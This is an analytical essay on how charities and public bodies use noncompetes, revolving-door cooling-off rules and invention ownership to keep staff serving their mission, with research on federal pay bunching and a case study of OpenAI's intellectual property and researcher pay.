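There is a legal argument that charities should not use noncompetes at all. Courts that uphold noncompetes usually require the employer to have a legitimate interest beyond avoiding competition. A charity receives tax exemption because it benefits the public, not itself. If a paediatrician leaves a charitable hospital and treats the same children across the road, the public still benefits, so the hospital has lost nothing that the law should protect.

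Hospitals can reply that they need the income. Nonprofit hospitals often use income from well-insured patients to pay for the care of uninsured patients. Suppose a heart specialist's patients bring in $600,000 a year more than their care costs, and the money keeps a free clinic open. If she takes those patients to a private practice, they will get equally good care, but the clinic may close.

Which argument is stronger depends on who the new employer's patients are. Suppose ten doctors at a charitable hospital want to join a private clinic in the same county. With a noncompete that covers the county, six stay at the hospital and four move away.

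| Doctors, out of ten | Without a noncompete | With a noncompete |
|---|---:|---:|
| Still at the hospital | 0 | 6 |
| Still treating patients in the county | 10 | 6 |
| Still treating uninsured patients in the county, if the clinic refuses them | 0 | 6 |

The noncompete gives the hospital six more doctors but leaves the county with four fewer overall. If the private clinic accepts everyone, the noncompete harms the people the hospital exists to serve. But if the clinic turns away uninsured patients, the noncompete protects the people who most need the hospital.

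The hospital would also try to replace anyone who left. If it could do so quickly, uninsured patients would lose little without the noncompete, and the county would end up with more doctors. The case for the clause is therefore strongest in remote places, where a vacancy may last for years. But the clause also does the most harm there if a doctor quits anyway, because a doctor who then leaves the area is just as hard to replace. Candidates for jobs in remote places are also the most likely to worry about having to move again.

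A typical noncompete restricts a doctor who wants to open a free clinic nearby as much as one who wants to earn more at a private clinic. A hospital could agree not to enforce it against anyone who goes on treating the uninsured, which would bring the clause closer to its stated purpose. It could also ask for longer notice to give itself time to find a successor. An employer worried mainly about training costs can, under Washington's new law, recover part of what it paid for a course if the employee leaves without good cause within 18 months of starting.

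American lawyers follow a stricter rule: their professional ethics code generally forbids noncompetes, so that clients are free to keep the lawyer they trust. If the tenants' charity were American, it could not stop its best lawyer from leaving for another firm, and a tenant whose case she was handling could go with her. If she went to work for landlords instead, her duty of confidentiality would prevent her from using what former clients had told her, but she could still use her 15 years of experience in how tenants win.

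## Do cooling-off rules keep public officials loyal to their agency's purpose?

A bank supervisor who hopes to work for a bank she oversees could harm the public while still in office, by overlooking a violation or writing a weaker rule, whereas a lawyer who leaves a tenants' charity to work for landlords can harm tenants only after she has left. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated.

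American cooling-off rules are much milder. They seldom forbid a job and mostly restrict a former official's contact with her old agency. This makes her less useful to an employer that wants access to her former colleagues. If the employer would therefore pay her less, she has less to gain from pleasing it while in office.

### What American law forbids

Former federal employees may never contact their old agency about matters they worked on personally. For two years, they also may not contact it about matters under their responsibility in their last year. For one year, senior staff may not contact the agency on anyone's behalf about any matter, and may not represent or advise foreign entities.

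*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gives the example of a senior lawyer who leaves the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, for a firm that defends clients against it. For a year she can't write to SEC staff or attend meetings with them, even about a case that began after she left. But she can advise her new colleagues behind the scenes and discuss SEC business with members of Congress.

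The law defines senior staff mainly by basic salary, without bonuses or local supplements. The threshold was $172,400 in 2021.

### How bunching reveals the value of an outside job

An employee can avoid the one-year restrictions by earning slightly less than the threshold. If many do this, salaries will cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching.

Suppose the threshold is $170,000, and an agency would have 20 employees in every $1,000 salary band if there were no restriction.

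| Salary | Expected staff | Actual staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| $169,000 to $170,000 | 20 | 80 |
| $170,000 to $176,000 | 120 | 60 |
| $176,000 to $177,000 | 20 | 20 |

Sixty officials who could have earned up to $176,000 have kept their pay just under $170,000 to avoid the cooling-off restriction. Those who could earn more than $176,000 take the raise, so avoiding the restriction is worth about $6,000 a year to these officials.

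Kalmenovitz and colleagues explain this figure with a model. Let λ be the chance of a private job offer in a given year, V the present value of the private career it would start, and τ the share of that value the restriction would destroy. The most an employee will give up each year is

λ × τ × V.

If an official has a 10 per cent chance of an offer, a private career would be worth $3 million and the restriction would destroy 2 per cent of that value, the expected sacrifice is $6,000. This counts only what the restriction would take away, so the outside option itself is worth far more.

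Kalmenovitz and colleagues couldn't observe how many people would earn each salary without the rule, so they estimated this by fitting a smooth curve to salaries further from the threshold. They also allowed for the clusters that form naturally at the top of federal pay grades, where people wait for promotion.

### Officials who hold down their own pay

The researchers used about 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021. Of the 166 agencies large enough to analyse, 33 showed bunching. In those agencies, the largest sacrifice averaged $6,388 a year, and about half of the people who could have earned slightly more than the threshold stayed below it.

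Kalmenovitz and colleagues overstate this by describing it as half of the agencies' personnel. Only 4.3 per cent of the employees they could follow over time in these agencies ever earned a salary up to $5,000 below the threshold.

Bunching appeared at the SEC, the tax authority and several bank regulators, but not at the Social Security Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Aviation Administration. Agencies with bunching tended to have more freedom to write rules and bring lawsuits, and the industries that lobbied them paid higher wages. Bunching at the Bureau of Economic Analysis is harder to explain, because the bureau compiles statistics and regulates no industry. A ban on lobbying it should matter little to its economists, though some may want to advise foreign clients.

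The best evidence that the restriction causes salaries to bunch below the threshold comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt from it between 2003 and April 2014. Their salaries showed no bunching through 2013 and a clear cluster below the threshold afterwards. Repeating the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower showed bunching at only two agencies, so chance is unlikely to explain the bunching at 33 agencies under the real threshold.

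These officials hold down their own pay, unlike the Italian managers, whose pay was capped by law. As they approach the threshold, they receive fewer promotions and smaller raises, but they remain just as likely to receive a bonus, which doesn't count towards the threshold. Officials who kept their pay just below the threshold had received almost 30 per cent more promotions over their careers than others who earned within $50,000 of it. The rule may therefore lead some of the ablest officials to turn down senior posts.

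People who bunched were also about 5 percentage points more likely to leave government than similar colleagues. Those who left were more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists, though only about 0.2 per cent of all leavers did.

### Did the restriction make SEC lawyers stricter?

Bunching shows that officials care about private jobs, but not that they favour future employers. To test for favouritism, Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC enforcement lawyers earning up to $5,000 above the threshold with those earning up to $5,000 below it, before and after the exemption ended.

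Before the change, the two groups were about equally likely to bring a case in a given year. Afterwards, lawyers above the threshold became about 35 percentage points more likely to do so than those below it at the same office. The difference was mainly in contested cases and allegations of fraud, not in settlements. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that lawyers who had less to gain from a private job became less lenient.

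Another possible explanation is that lawyers who planned to leave kept their pay below the threshold to avoid the restriction, so those above it were increasingly people with no such plans. The share of the sample below the threshold rose from 64 to 94 per cent, leaving only a few dozen annual records of lawyers above it. In the simplest version of the comparison, the share who brought a case fell by 40 percentage points among lawyers below the threshold and hardly changed among those above it, as one would expect if the less active lawyers had moved below it. If so, the result would still suggest that people who hope to leave bring fewer cases, but not that the restriction changed anyone's behaviour.

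The researchers also found that agencies with bunching had about 15 per cent fewer regulations than other agencies. This is weak evidence of leniency, because a bank regulator and an environmental agency differ in many other ways.

### What the model predicts

Kalmenovitz and colleagues extended their model to estimate the effects of other rules. In the extended model, officials choose how lenient to be, and leniency raises their future private pay but may get them caught. The table shows the predicted changes from the current one-year restriction, averaged across 32 agencies with bunching.

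| Policy | Leniency | Supply of staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two-year restriction | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No restriction | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Leniency twice as costly to officials | −50% | −4.1% |

A longer restriction has little effect because officials can avoid it by turning down a raise. Those who turn one down give up more pay than before, so they have more reason to please a future employer to make up for the loss. For the SEC, the model predicts a slight rise in leniency. Closer monitoring works much better because officials cannot avoid it by refusing a raise, but it also puts off more recruits.

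Earlier drafts estimated the effect on companies in dollars. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a business school's summary of the April 2023 draft, doubling the restriction would raise compliance costs by about $240 million a year, and ending it would lower them by about $340 million. In their July draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that ending it would lower costs by $457 million. The observed results also changed between drafts, with the number of agencies with bunching going from 13 to 35 and then 33, and the typical sacrifice from $4,000 to $11,000 and then about $6,400. The dollar figures are therefore rough at best.

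If the model is right, the current restriction reduces leniency a little and recruitment hardly at all. But the recruitment figure depends on assuming that a 1 per cent rise in expected lifetime earnings attracts only 0.25 per cent more staff. The figure is also only a headcount, so it would not show a loss of the best applicants.

### Congressional staff and the 2007 law

Congress places a similar restriction on its own staff. It applies for one year after they leave to those who earned at least 75 per cent of a member's salary, a threshold that has been $130,500 since 2009. Former House staff may not contact the offices they worked for, and former Senate staff may not contact any Senate office.

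The threshold dates from 1989, but enforcement was weak until the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, which followed a lobbying scandal. Congress must now tell departing staff whether the restriction covers them and publish the details, so lobbying firms can check whom a job candidate may contact.

In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching analysed the pay of 59,471 full-time congressional staff between 2001 and 2016. Before the law, the number of staff changed smoothly around the 75 per cent pay threshold. After the law, it dropped by about 18 per cent at that threshold. The drop was larger in the Senate, where the restriction is broader. Congressional offices set pay flexibly, and a senior staffer told Wirsching about a colleague who had turned down a raise to avoid the restriction.

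Some staff moved from above the threshold to below it. They were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely than other staff to leave for lobbying by the end of the following year, compared with an average rate of 1.5 per cent. Fewer than a tenth of these moves involved a demotion, so most of these staff seem to have accepted less pay for a job of the same rank.

In the year they left Congress, staff who had moved below the pay threshold brought in an estimated $215,000 in lobbying revenue, compared with $98,000 for staff covered by the restriction. The gap had almost disappeared by the second year after they left, when everyone could contact Congress again. The sample is small, so it is uncertain exactly when the gap narrowed, but the pattern suggests that clients were paying for access.

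The restriction therefore affects the people it covers. A lobbyist who cannot call her old colleagues is worth much less to clients for a year, which is why others take steps to avoid the restriction. Wirsching notes that only a small fraction of staff avoided it and that the law may have slowed the move into lobbying somewhat. She did not measure whether staff who hoped to become lobbyists gave worse advice while still in Congress.

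### Private employers may want strict regulators

A bank might prefer a supervisor who has proved she can find problems to one who overlooked them. If so, the prospect of a private job would encourage regulators to work harder and learn more. The economists Amit Seru, David Lucca and Francesco Trebbi doubt that the revolving door is to blame for weak regulation, according to PBS.

The evidence varies by profession. In the research that Kalmenovitz and colleagues review, patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, as the critics would expect. But lenient bank regulators struggled to find private jobs, while aggressive SEC trial lawyers were more likely to get them.

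Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move between government and industry enforce rules more strictly and manage more complex rules than their colleagues do. Kalmenovitz is also an author of the study on bunching, and the two studies' findings are compatible. Companies may recruit the most capable regulators, who are stricter on average, while the hope of a job still makes them somewhat more lenient than they would otherwise be.

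Performance pay provides further evidence that employers value hard work. Nine American financial regulators began to link pay to results between 1981 and 2006. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) compared each with agencies that had not yet done so. Staff contributed to more new rules after the change, but voluntary departures rose by 43 to 57 per cent. Those who left started on private-sector salaries 53 to 69 per cent higher than those of people who left the comparison agencies. Chen and colleagues think that staff gained skills by working harder, and that clearer performance records helped employers identify them.

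The people most likely to leave had joined during recessions or given up little pay to enter government. This is indirect evidence of commitment, since someone who joined in a recession may have had few choices, but it suggests that past sacrifices can help an agency predict who will stay when outside offers improve. People who had done poorly under the old pay system also left in greater numbers, as did staff at agencies where employees distrusted the evaluations.

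### Who is put off by a restriction?

Regulators may also accept a lower salary now because they expect a better-paid private job later, as De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*. An agency that closes off that job may have to pay more or hire less able people. De Chiara and Schwarz favour a conditional restriction that would still let skilled regulators take up attractive careers.

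Observed evidence that exit restrictions discourage recruits comes from elected politicians. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, studied state legislatures as different states adopted restrictions. Fewer new candidates ran for office, sitting members were less likely to leave, and more elections went uncontested. The fall in new candidates was largest among independents and moderates. A bank examiner doesn't have to win an election, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agencies. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the prediction, from the model of federal agencies, that restrictions barely affect recruitment.

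Better-designed restrictions could reduce evasion without lasting longer. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that restrictions could increase gradually with pay, so that no single raise would trigger a ban. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) recommends different rules for different agencies and private-sector roles. A limit on contact with the government restricts a lobbyist far more than an analyst who never deals with it.

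Other mission organisations could tie a restriction to a person's duties, regardless of pay, so that nobody could avoid it by turning down a raise. For example, a housing association could bar the employee who awards its repair contracts from bidding for its work on a builder's behalf for a year after she leaves.

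## Does owning employees' inventions keep them in the service of the mission?

A housing association can stop a former employee from bidding for its repair contracts, but she may have left with an invention worth more than those contracts. Suppose she spent her last year there designing a cheap device that detects damp before it damages a wall. If she owns the design, she can sell it to a firm that serves only luxury hotels. If the association owns it, it can fit the device in all its flats and let other landlords copy it, but it can also sell the design to the same firm.

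### Who owns an invention by default

In the United States, an invention belongs to its inventor, even if she made it at work. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), Chief Justice John Roberts traced this rule to the first patent law of 1790. An employer normally gets the rights only if the inventor grants them in writing, though there is an exception for someone hired to solve a particular problem. An employer whose time and tools went into an invention may have a right to use it without owning it.

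Other rules make the employer the owner by default. Under American copyright law, an employer owns the code its programmers write as part of their jobs. In Britain, employers own most inventions that staff make in the course of their normal duties.

An invention assignment removes doubt about who owns an employee's inventions, and the employer can then patent them, license them or prevent others from using them. Some states limit which inventions an employer can claim. In California, for example, an employer cannot claim an invention that an employee made in her own time with her own equipment, unless it relates to the employer's business or to her work there.

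### Inventions made after leaving

An engineer could have an idea in March, resign in April and apply for a patent in May. To prevent this, some contracts include a holdover clause, which also gives the employer ownership of inventions made for a period after the employee leaves.

These clauses can work much like noncompetes. A new employer has little reason to hire an inventor if her old employer will own what she invents. She may therefore be unable to use her skills for a year, even though no contract forbids her to take the job.

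Courts have been wary of holdover clauses, which give employers rights to inventions that employees make after leaving. Armand Ciavatta invented a device to support mine roofs shortly after the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand dismissed him, and the company claimed it under a one-year holdover clause. New Jersey's highest court ruled in 1988 that employers may use such clauses only within reasonable limits, and let Ciavatta keep his invention because he had not relied on the company's secrets. In 2020 a federal appeals court, applying Californian law, went further and struck down a clause covering a former employee's later designs for surfing attractions. It ruled that the clause restrained him from working in his trade.

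### How its wording cost Stanford a patent case

Mark Holodniy joined Stanford University as a research fellow around 1988 and signed a contract in which he "agree[d] to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor then sent him to Cetus to learn to use a technique for copying DNA that the small company had developed. Before Cetus let him in, he signed a visitor's agreement stating that he "do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of his access.

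Holodniy spent nine months at Cetus, working with its staff on a way to measure how much HIV is in a patient's blood. After he returned to Stanford, the university refined the method, had him sign a further assignment and obtained three patents. Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus in 1991 and turned the method into a test kit that hospitals worldwide now use. Stanford sued Roche for infringement in 2005.

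The appeals court treated Holodniy's contract with Stanford as a promise to transfer his rights later. His agreement with Cetus was itself a transfer, which took effect without further paperwork once there was an invention. He therefore had no rights left when he later signed them over to Stanford. This made Roche a co-owner of the patents, and Stanford could not sue it for using them.

Stanford signed its contract first and would have won under an older rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds the Bayh-Dole Act Only Lets Employers Keep What* (2011) explains that the outcome followed from *FilmTec*, a 1991 appeals court decision that three of the nine Supreme Court justices were open to reconsidering. The majority did not rule on the contract wording. Holland & Knight's *Universities and Other Federal Contractors Need Assignments to Retain Title to Inventions* (2011) advised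 universities to obtain express assignments from consultants as well as employees.

Stanford lost control of the method and any royalties from Roche because of the drafting error. It is much less clear that patients lost anything, since Roche ran the clinical trials and sold the test worldwide. If Stanford had won, it could have spent the royalties on research, but they could also have made the test more expensive.

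### What the Bayh–Dole Act settles

Stanford also claimed that the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 gave it Holodniy's rights automatically, because the US government had paid for some of the research. The act lets universities and other contractors "elect to retain title" to inventions made with federal money.

The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Roberts reasoned that nobody can retain what they don't already have, so the act applies only after the inventor has assigned the invention to the university. He also pointed out that on Stanford's reading, a single dollar of federal money could deprive an inventor of her rights, even if she had the idea before the university hired her.

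The act does settle what the university and the government owe each other. The university must disclose the invention, decide within two years whether to keep ownership, and apply for a patent in time. If it fails to, the government may take ownership. The funding agency also receives a free licence to use the invention. Its "march-in rights" let it license someone else if, for example, the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to use.

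A term that binds the owner of an invention protects the public only if somebody is willing to enforce it. For more than 40 years, no agency used its march-in rights. In 2003 the drug company Abbott raised the American price of ritonavir, an HIV drug developed partly with federal money, by about 400 per cent. The National Institutes of Health refused a petition to march in because it did not consider the act a tool for controlling prices.

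### What happened when professors lost their inventions

Until 2003, Norwegian professors owned their inventions under an exception to employment law known as the professor's privilege. A reform then gave the rights to the universities, which typically kept two thirds of the income and gave the inventor the rest.

In *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (2018), Hvide and Jones used records of Norwegian workers, firms and patents to measure the effect of the reform. They compared how often university researchers and other Norwegians, including people with similar education, started companies before and after it. They also compared university researchers' patenting rates with those of other inventors. Both rates fell by about 50 per cent among university researchers. Their start-ups and patents after the reform also scored lower on measures of quality, so the reform did not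 only discourage people with weak ideas.

A simple rule explains why ownership might matter this much. Let V be the value of developing an idea, s the professor's share of it and c what the extra work costs her. She goes ahead if

s × V > c.

Suppose a university employee has an idea worth €300,000 and would need to be paid €150,000 to give up her evenings and weekends to develop it. She develops it if she owns all of it, but not if she gets a one-third share, which would be worth €100,000. If the university's patent office knows the right companies and can double the idea's value to €600,000, her third is worth €200,000 and she develops it.

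German results fit this rule. Germany ended its professor's privilege in 2002, and the economist Dirk Czarnitzki and colleagues compared professors with researchers at public institutes, whose employers had owned their inventions all along. After the change, patenting by professors fell overall. It fell among those who already had contacts in industry but rose among those without such contacts, who had the most to gain from a university patent office.

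Denmark gave universities the rights to their researchers' inventions in 2000, while Sweden left them with professors. Finn Valentin and Rasmus Lund Jensen compared patents from biotechnology companies in the two countries and found that Danish academics became less likely to appear as inventors on Danish companies' patents. Foreign academics partly replaced them, which suggests the companies still wanted academic help but found it harder to get in Denmark.

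### Did useful knowledge disappear?

Fewer patents do not necessarily mean less knowledge. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so a professor who publishes a diagnostic method without patenting it may do more good than one who sells it to a single company. Patenting may do more good for a drug, because a company will rarely pay for clinical trials if any competitor can copy the result. A fall in patenting could therefore help patients in some fields and harm them in others.

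Some inventions may also have gone unrecorded. A professor who expects only a third of the income could pass her idea informally to a company in return for consulting fees, and the company could name its own engineer as the inventor. Patent records would then show a loss even though the company was using the idea. This explains the fall in start-ups less convincingly, since a professor who founds a company usually appears in its records.

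Professors who stopped founding companies may have spent more time on teaching or basic research. Some may also have hurried to start companies before the Norwegian law changed, which would make the fall in start-ups look larger than it was. But Hvide and Jones followed start-ups for several years after the reform, longer than such a rush would affect the figures.

These objections weaken the claim that society lost half of what the professors would have contributed, but not the finding that inventors respond strongly to their share of the gains. Most mission organisations differ from a Norwegian university because their engineers develop inventions in working hours, with the employer's equipment, and have never owned the results. But a charity that depends on staff to report unexpected discoveries has a problem similar to the university's. It can keep ownership and still give inventors a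 generous share of any income, such as the 30 per cent that German law guarantees university inventors.

### Terms that bind the owner

An assignment protects the housing association's damp detector from the employee who designed it, but not from the association's board. A board that has drifted from the mission can sell the design, license it exclusively or leave it unused. An organisation can prevent that only by accepting terms that limit what it can do with its own property.

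| Arrangement | How it works | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership alone | Staff assign their inventions to the organisation | Sell, license or shelve them |
| Funder's access condition | A grant requires the results to be affordable or public | Anything the grant does not forbid |
| Licence for poor countries | A company that licenses an invention must allow cheap copies there | Charge full prices elsewhere |
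| Assignment to the Free Software Foundation | Programmers transfer copyright to a charity, which promises to keep the code free | Choose among free licences |
| Copyleft | Anyone who distributes a modified version must release it on the same terms | Offer the code on other terms too, if it owns all of it |
| Asset lock | The law reserves an organisation's assets for its purpose | Sell at market value and keep the money for that purpose |

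The case of the HIV drug stavudine shows why ownership by a mission organisation may not be enough to protect the mission. Yale University held the patent on using the drug against HIV and had licensed it exclusively to the company Bristol-Myers Squibb. In early 2001 the charity Médecins Sans Frontières asked Yale to allow cheap copies in South Africa, and Yale replied that the licence prevented this. Students protested, as did William Prusoff, one of the scientists whose research had led to the patent. Within weeks the company agreed not to enforce its rights in South Africa. The campaign would have been unnecessary if the original licence had included a clause allowing cheap copies in poor countries.

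Funders can require such a clause in advance. The Gates Foundation asks the organisations it funds to make their products available and affordable to the people who most need them in developing countries. The condition is useful because the funder has its own reasons to enforce it and can refuse the next grant. It is less effective against a company that no longer needs the funder's money.

Copyleft binds only people who need the licence. The copyright owner doesn't need one, and can offer the same code on different terms. In August 2023 the software company HashiCorp moved future versions of Terraform, a widely used tool for managing computer systems, from an open-source licence to one that barred competitors from selling it as a service. Outside programmers had signed agreements that allowed this, and they could not reverse the decision. But HashiCorp could not withdraw the versions it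 had already released, so opponents of the change used the last open-source version to start a rival project called OpenTofu.

No company could do the same to Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Thousands of programmers and their employers each own the parts they wrote, and nearly all of them would have to agree to a change of licence. This shared ownership has protected the openness of Linux better than a single owner's good intentions could have. The Free Software Foundation instead collects copyright in one place, which makes it easier to sue people who break the licence. Programmers who assign their code to the foundation have to trust it, though it promises to keep the code free and they can enforce that promise.

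Asset locks usually protect the value of property, not the property itself. When the nonprofit insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company in the 1990s, regulators made it give its value to charity, and two foundations received more than $3 billion to spend on Californians' health. The insurance business that the nonprofit had existed to run went to shareholders. If an organisation's main asset is an invention that could do harm in the wrong hands, this kind of lock would still allow the sale the organisation most wants to prevent.

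Permanent terms are risky too, because an organisation cannot relax them if it learns something new. For example, a laboratory that has permanently promised to publish everything must publish even a method it later finds to be dangerous.

### Where OpenAI's intellectual property went

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that said it planned both to own its technology and to share it. Under its December 2015 certificate of incorporation, it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", as OpenAI (2025) recounted in a court filing. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it would regularly release its research and share its software under open-source licences. It had no plans to develop commercial products. It also intended to "retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to the Associated Press'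 *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

None of this bound OpenAI very tightly. "Seek to" and "when applicable" left the decision with the board, and outsiders cannot rely on a statement of plans in a tax application as they could on a licence. Not all the founders expected full openness to last. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building advanced AI, and Elon Musk replied "Yup".

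It is hard to value what the nonprofit owned from its accounts. Its 2018 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists intangible assets of $31,495, less than a tenth of what it paid several of its researchers that year. Organisations generally record research as an expense when they do it, so inventions developed in-house barely appear on the balance sheet, even if a buyer would pay a lot for them.

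In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. OpenAI announced that the partnership's first duty was to the nonprofit's charter, and that all investors and employees signed agreements accepting this. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. But in the same announcement OpenAI warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

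In April 2020 the nonprofit amended its certificate, replacing its aim to "open source" its technology for the public benefit with an aim to "distribute" it. A paid service fits the new wording far more easily than the old. Later that year OpenAI offered selected developers access to GPT-3, a language model, through such a service and did not release the model itself.

The nonprofit's 2020 tax return, also published by Siviq, records that it "contributed assets" to the partnership. That statement does not itemise or value the assets, but it describes several safeguards: the nonprofit controlled the partnership, the partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of profit, and contracts with the nonprofit had to be on market terms or better. The return credits GPT-3 to work done through the partnership, so the most valuable technology may never have belonged directly to the nonprofit.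 The partnership could have developed it from the start, using earlier research that the nonprofit had contributed.

Microsoft, which first invested in 2019, also received rights to the technology. Under terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, while it was changing its legal form, Microsoft kept its rights to the architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of OpenAI's models. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods was to end by 2030. In early 2026 OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft still had an exclusive licence. Even if the nonprofit had kept formal title to every patent and line of code, a licence this broad would still have opened the technology to commercial use.

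Musk, who had left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI over these changes. He argued that it had abandoned its mission by moving intellectual property and employees to a for-profit company in exchange for a stake in that company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out that the verdict left open whether the transfer was consistent with OpenAI's purpose.

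OpenAI had also argued before the trial that Musk had no right to bring such a claim, because he had given his money through other charities, for general purposes and without binding restrictions. OpenAI received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, and reported to the tax authority that donors had placed no restrictions on any of it. A donor who wanted the research to stay open could have made that a condition of the gift, as the Gates Foundation does. Without such conditions, enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general.

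The nonprofit did show that an owner can refuse to sell. In February 2025, Musk's lawyer sent a letter of intent on behalf of a group of buyers who wanted to acquire all of the nonprofit's assets (Toberoff, 2025), and the board rejected the offer.

Whether the transfer served the mission depends on what the mission required. OpenAI says that it needed far more capital than donors would give, and that its commercial products, many of them free to use, spread the benefits. It has also continued to release some models openly, including two in August 2025. Critics can reply that OpenAI promised the public research it could use without permission, but delivered a service that the company can charge for or withdraw. A binding open-source clause in 2015 would have held OpenAI to that promise, but it would also have required the company to release later models even to people who wanted to misuse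 them, and might have left it without the money to build those models.

### Knowledge that nobody can assign

An assignment transfers an engineer's inventions, code and documents, but not her judgement about which experiments are worth running or her memory of those that failed.

The laboratory-equipment company Bio-Rad claimed part ownership of inventions that two of its former scientists made after leaving to help found a competitor, 10X Genomics. Bio-Rad argued that the scientists had developed some of the underlying ideas while still under contract. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2021, holding that the contract covered intellectual property that existed during their employment, not every idea that later contributed to an invention.

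Trade secret law fills part of the gap, since it can stop a former employee from using confidential designs or data. But misuse is as hard to prove as a breach of a confidentiality agreement. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Musk's AI company, xAI, that accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets by hiring its staff, but let xAI amend its claim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as finding that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

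A nonprofit can lose know-how even when nobody joins a competitor. OpenAI's nonprofit reported 113 employees in 2018 and 11 in 2020, after most of the work had moved to the partnership. Even if the nonprofit had kept all the patents and code it owned in 2018, it would have had almost nobody left who knew how to build the next model.

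## Could a nonprofit AI laboratory hold its researchers on limited pay?

Most of the staff who left OpenAI's nonprofit payroll went to a partnership that, unlike a charity, could give them a financial stake. OpenAI's founders had first tried to recruit without offering a stake. Days before the launch in December 2015, Elon Musk wrote in a draft announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and expressed hope that the best researchers would care more about the goal. The draft is in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the founders' messages, most of them from the court record of Musk's later lawsuit.

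### How the first pay scale gave way

On launch day, co-founder Sam Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had recruited. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore rival offers.

The founding team also received shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. Altman had told Musk that June that researchers could do very well financially, but that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Someone whose shares depend on hundreds of unrelated start-ups earns almost nothing extra by turning research into a product. A pay cap is meant to remove the same temptation, but it also removes the chance of wealth. Musk disliked the scheme and thought it made people's incentives less clear.

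By February 2016, OpenAI's standard offer to recruits was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000. Greg Brockman, the co-founder in charge of hiring, told Musk what some researchers could earn elsewhere and asked whether OpenAI should keep its flat pay scale. The table compares his figures with what OpenAI later paid, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

| Researcher | Yearly pay or offer elsewhere | What happened |
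|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | Joined; earned $508,584 in 2017 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook) | Stayed at Facebook until 2023 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, mostly in shares (Google) | Joined; earned $808,243 in 2016; returned to Google in 2017 |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | Joined; earned $275,000 in 2016 |

Musk replied, "Let's go higher", because he thought DeepMind would win otherwise. Goodfellow's $808,243 covered only part of the year, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*, so the flat scale had lasted a few months at most. The payments were lawful because American charities may pay what similar employers pay.

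Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, received $1.9 million in 2016, including a base salary of $900,000. He said he had turned down "offers for multiple times the dollar amount", according to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*. Even if the best offer was only twice as much, he must have valued OpenAI's other attractions at $1.9 million or more that year. Those attractions may have included his colleagues and the hope of later wealth as well as the mission.

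His pay then fell to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018, and he stayed. He may have stayed out of commitment, or because he expected a stake in a for-profit company, which he and the other founders had been discussing since 2017. Some of his colleagues left. Musk helped recruit the researcher Andrej Karpathy to his car company, Tesla, as OpenAI's lawyer pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk was on OpenAI's board at the time, so one of the nonprofit's directors was competing with it for staff. He had also given several early employees Teslas, according to Courthouse News.

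### What the accounts show about salaries and computers

OpenAI's spending changed quickly in its first three years. The figures below come from tax returns that Siviq reproduces.

| Year | Total spending | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $7.1 million (63%) | $2.3 million (21%) |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $15.4 million (30%) | $30.6 million (59%) |

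OpenAI spent slightly less on pay and benefits in 2018 than the $15.8 million it spent in 2017, so staff costs account for none of the $22.9 million increase in its total spending. In 2018, the last full year before it created its for-profit arm, OpenAI spent about twice as much on cloud computing as on staff.

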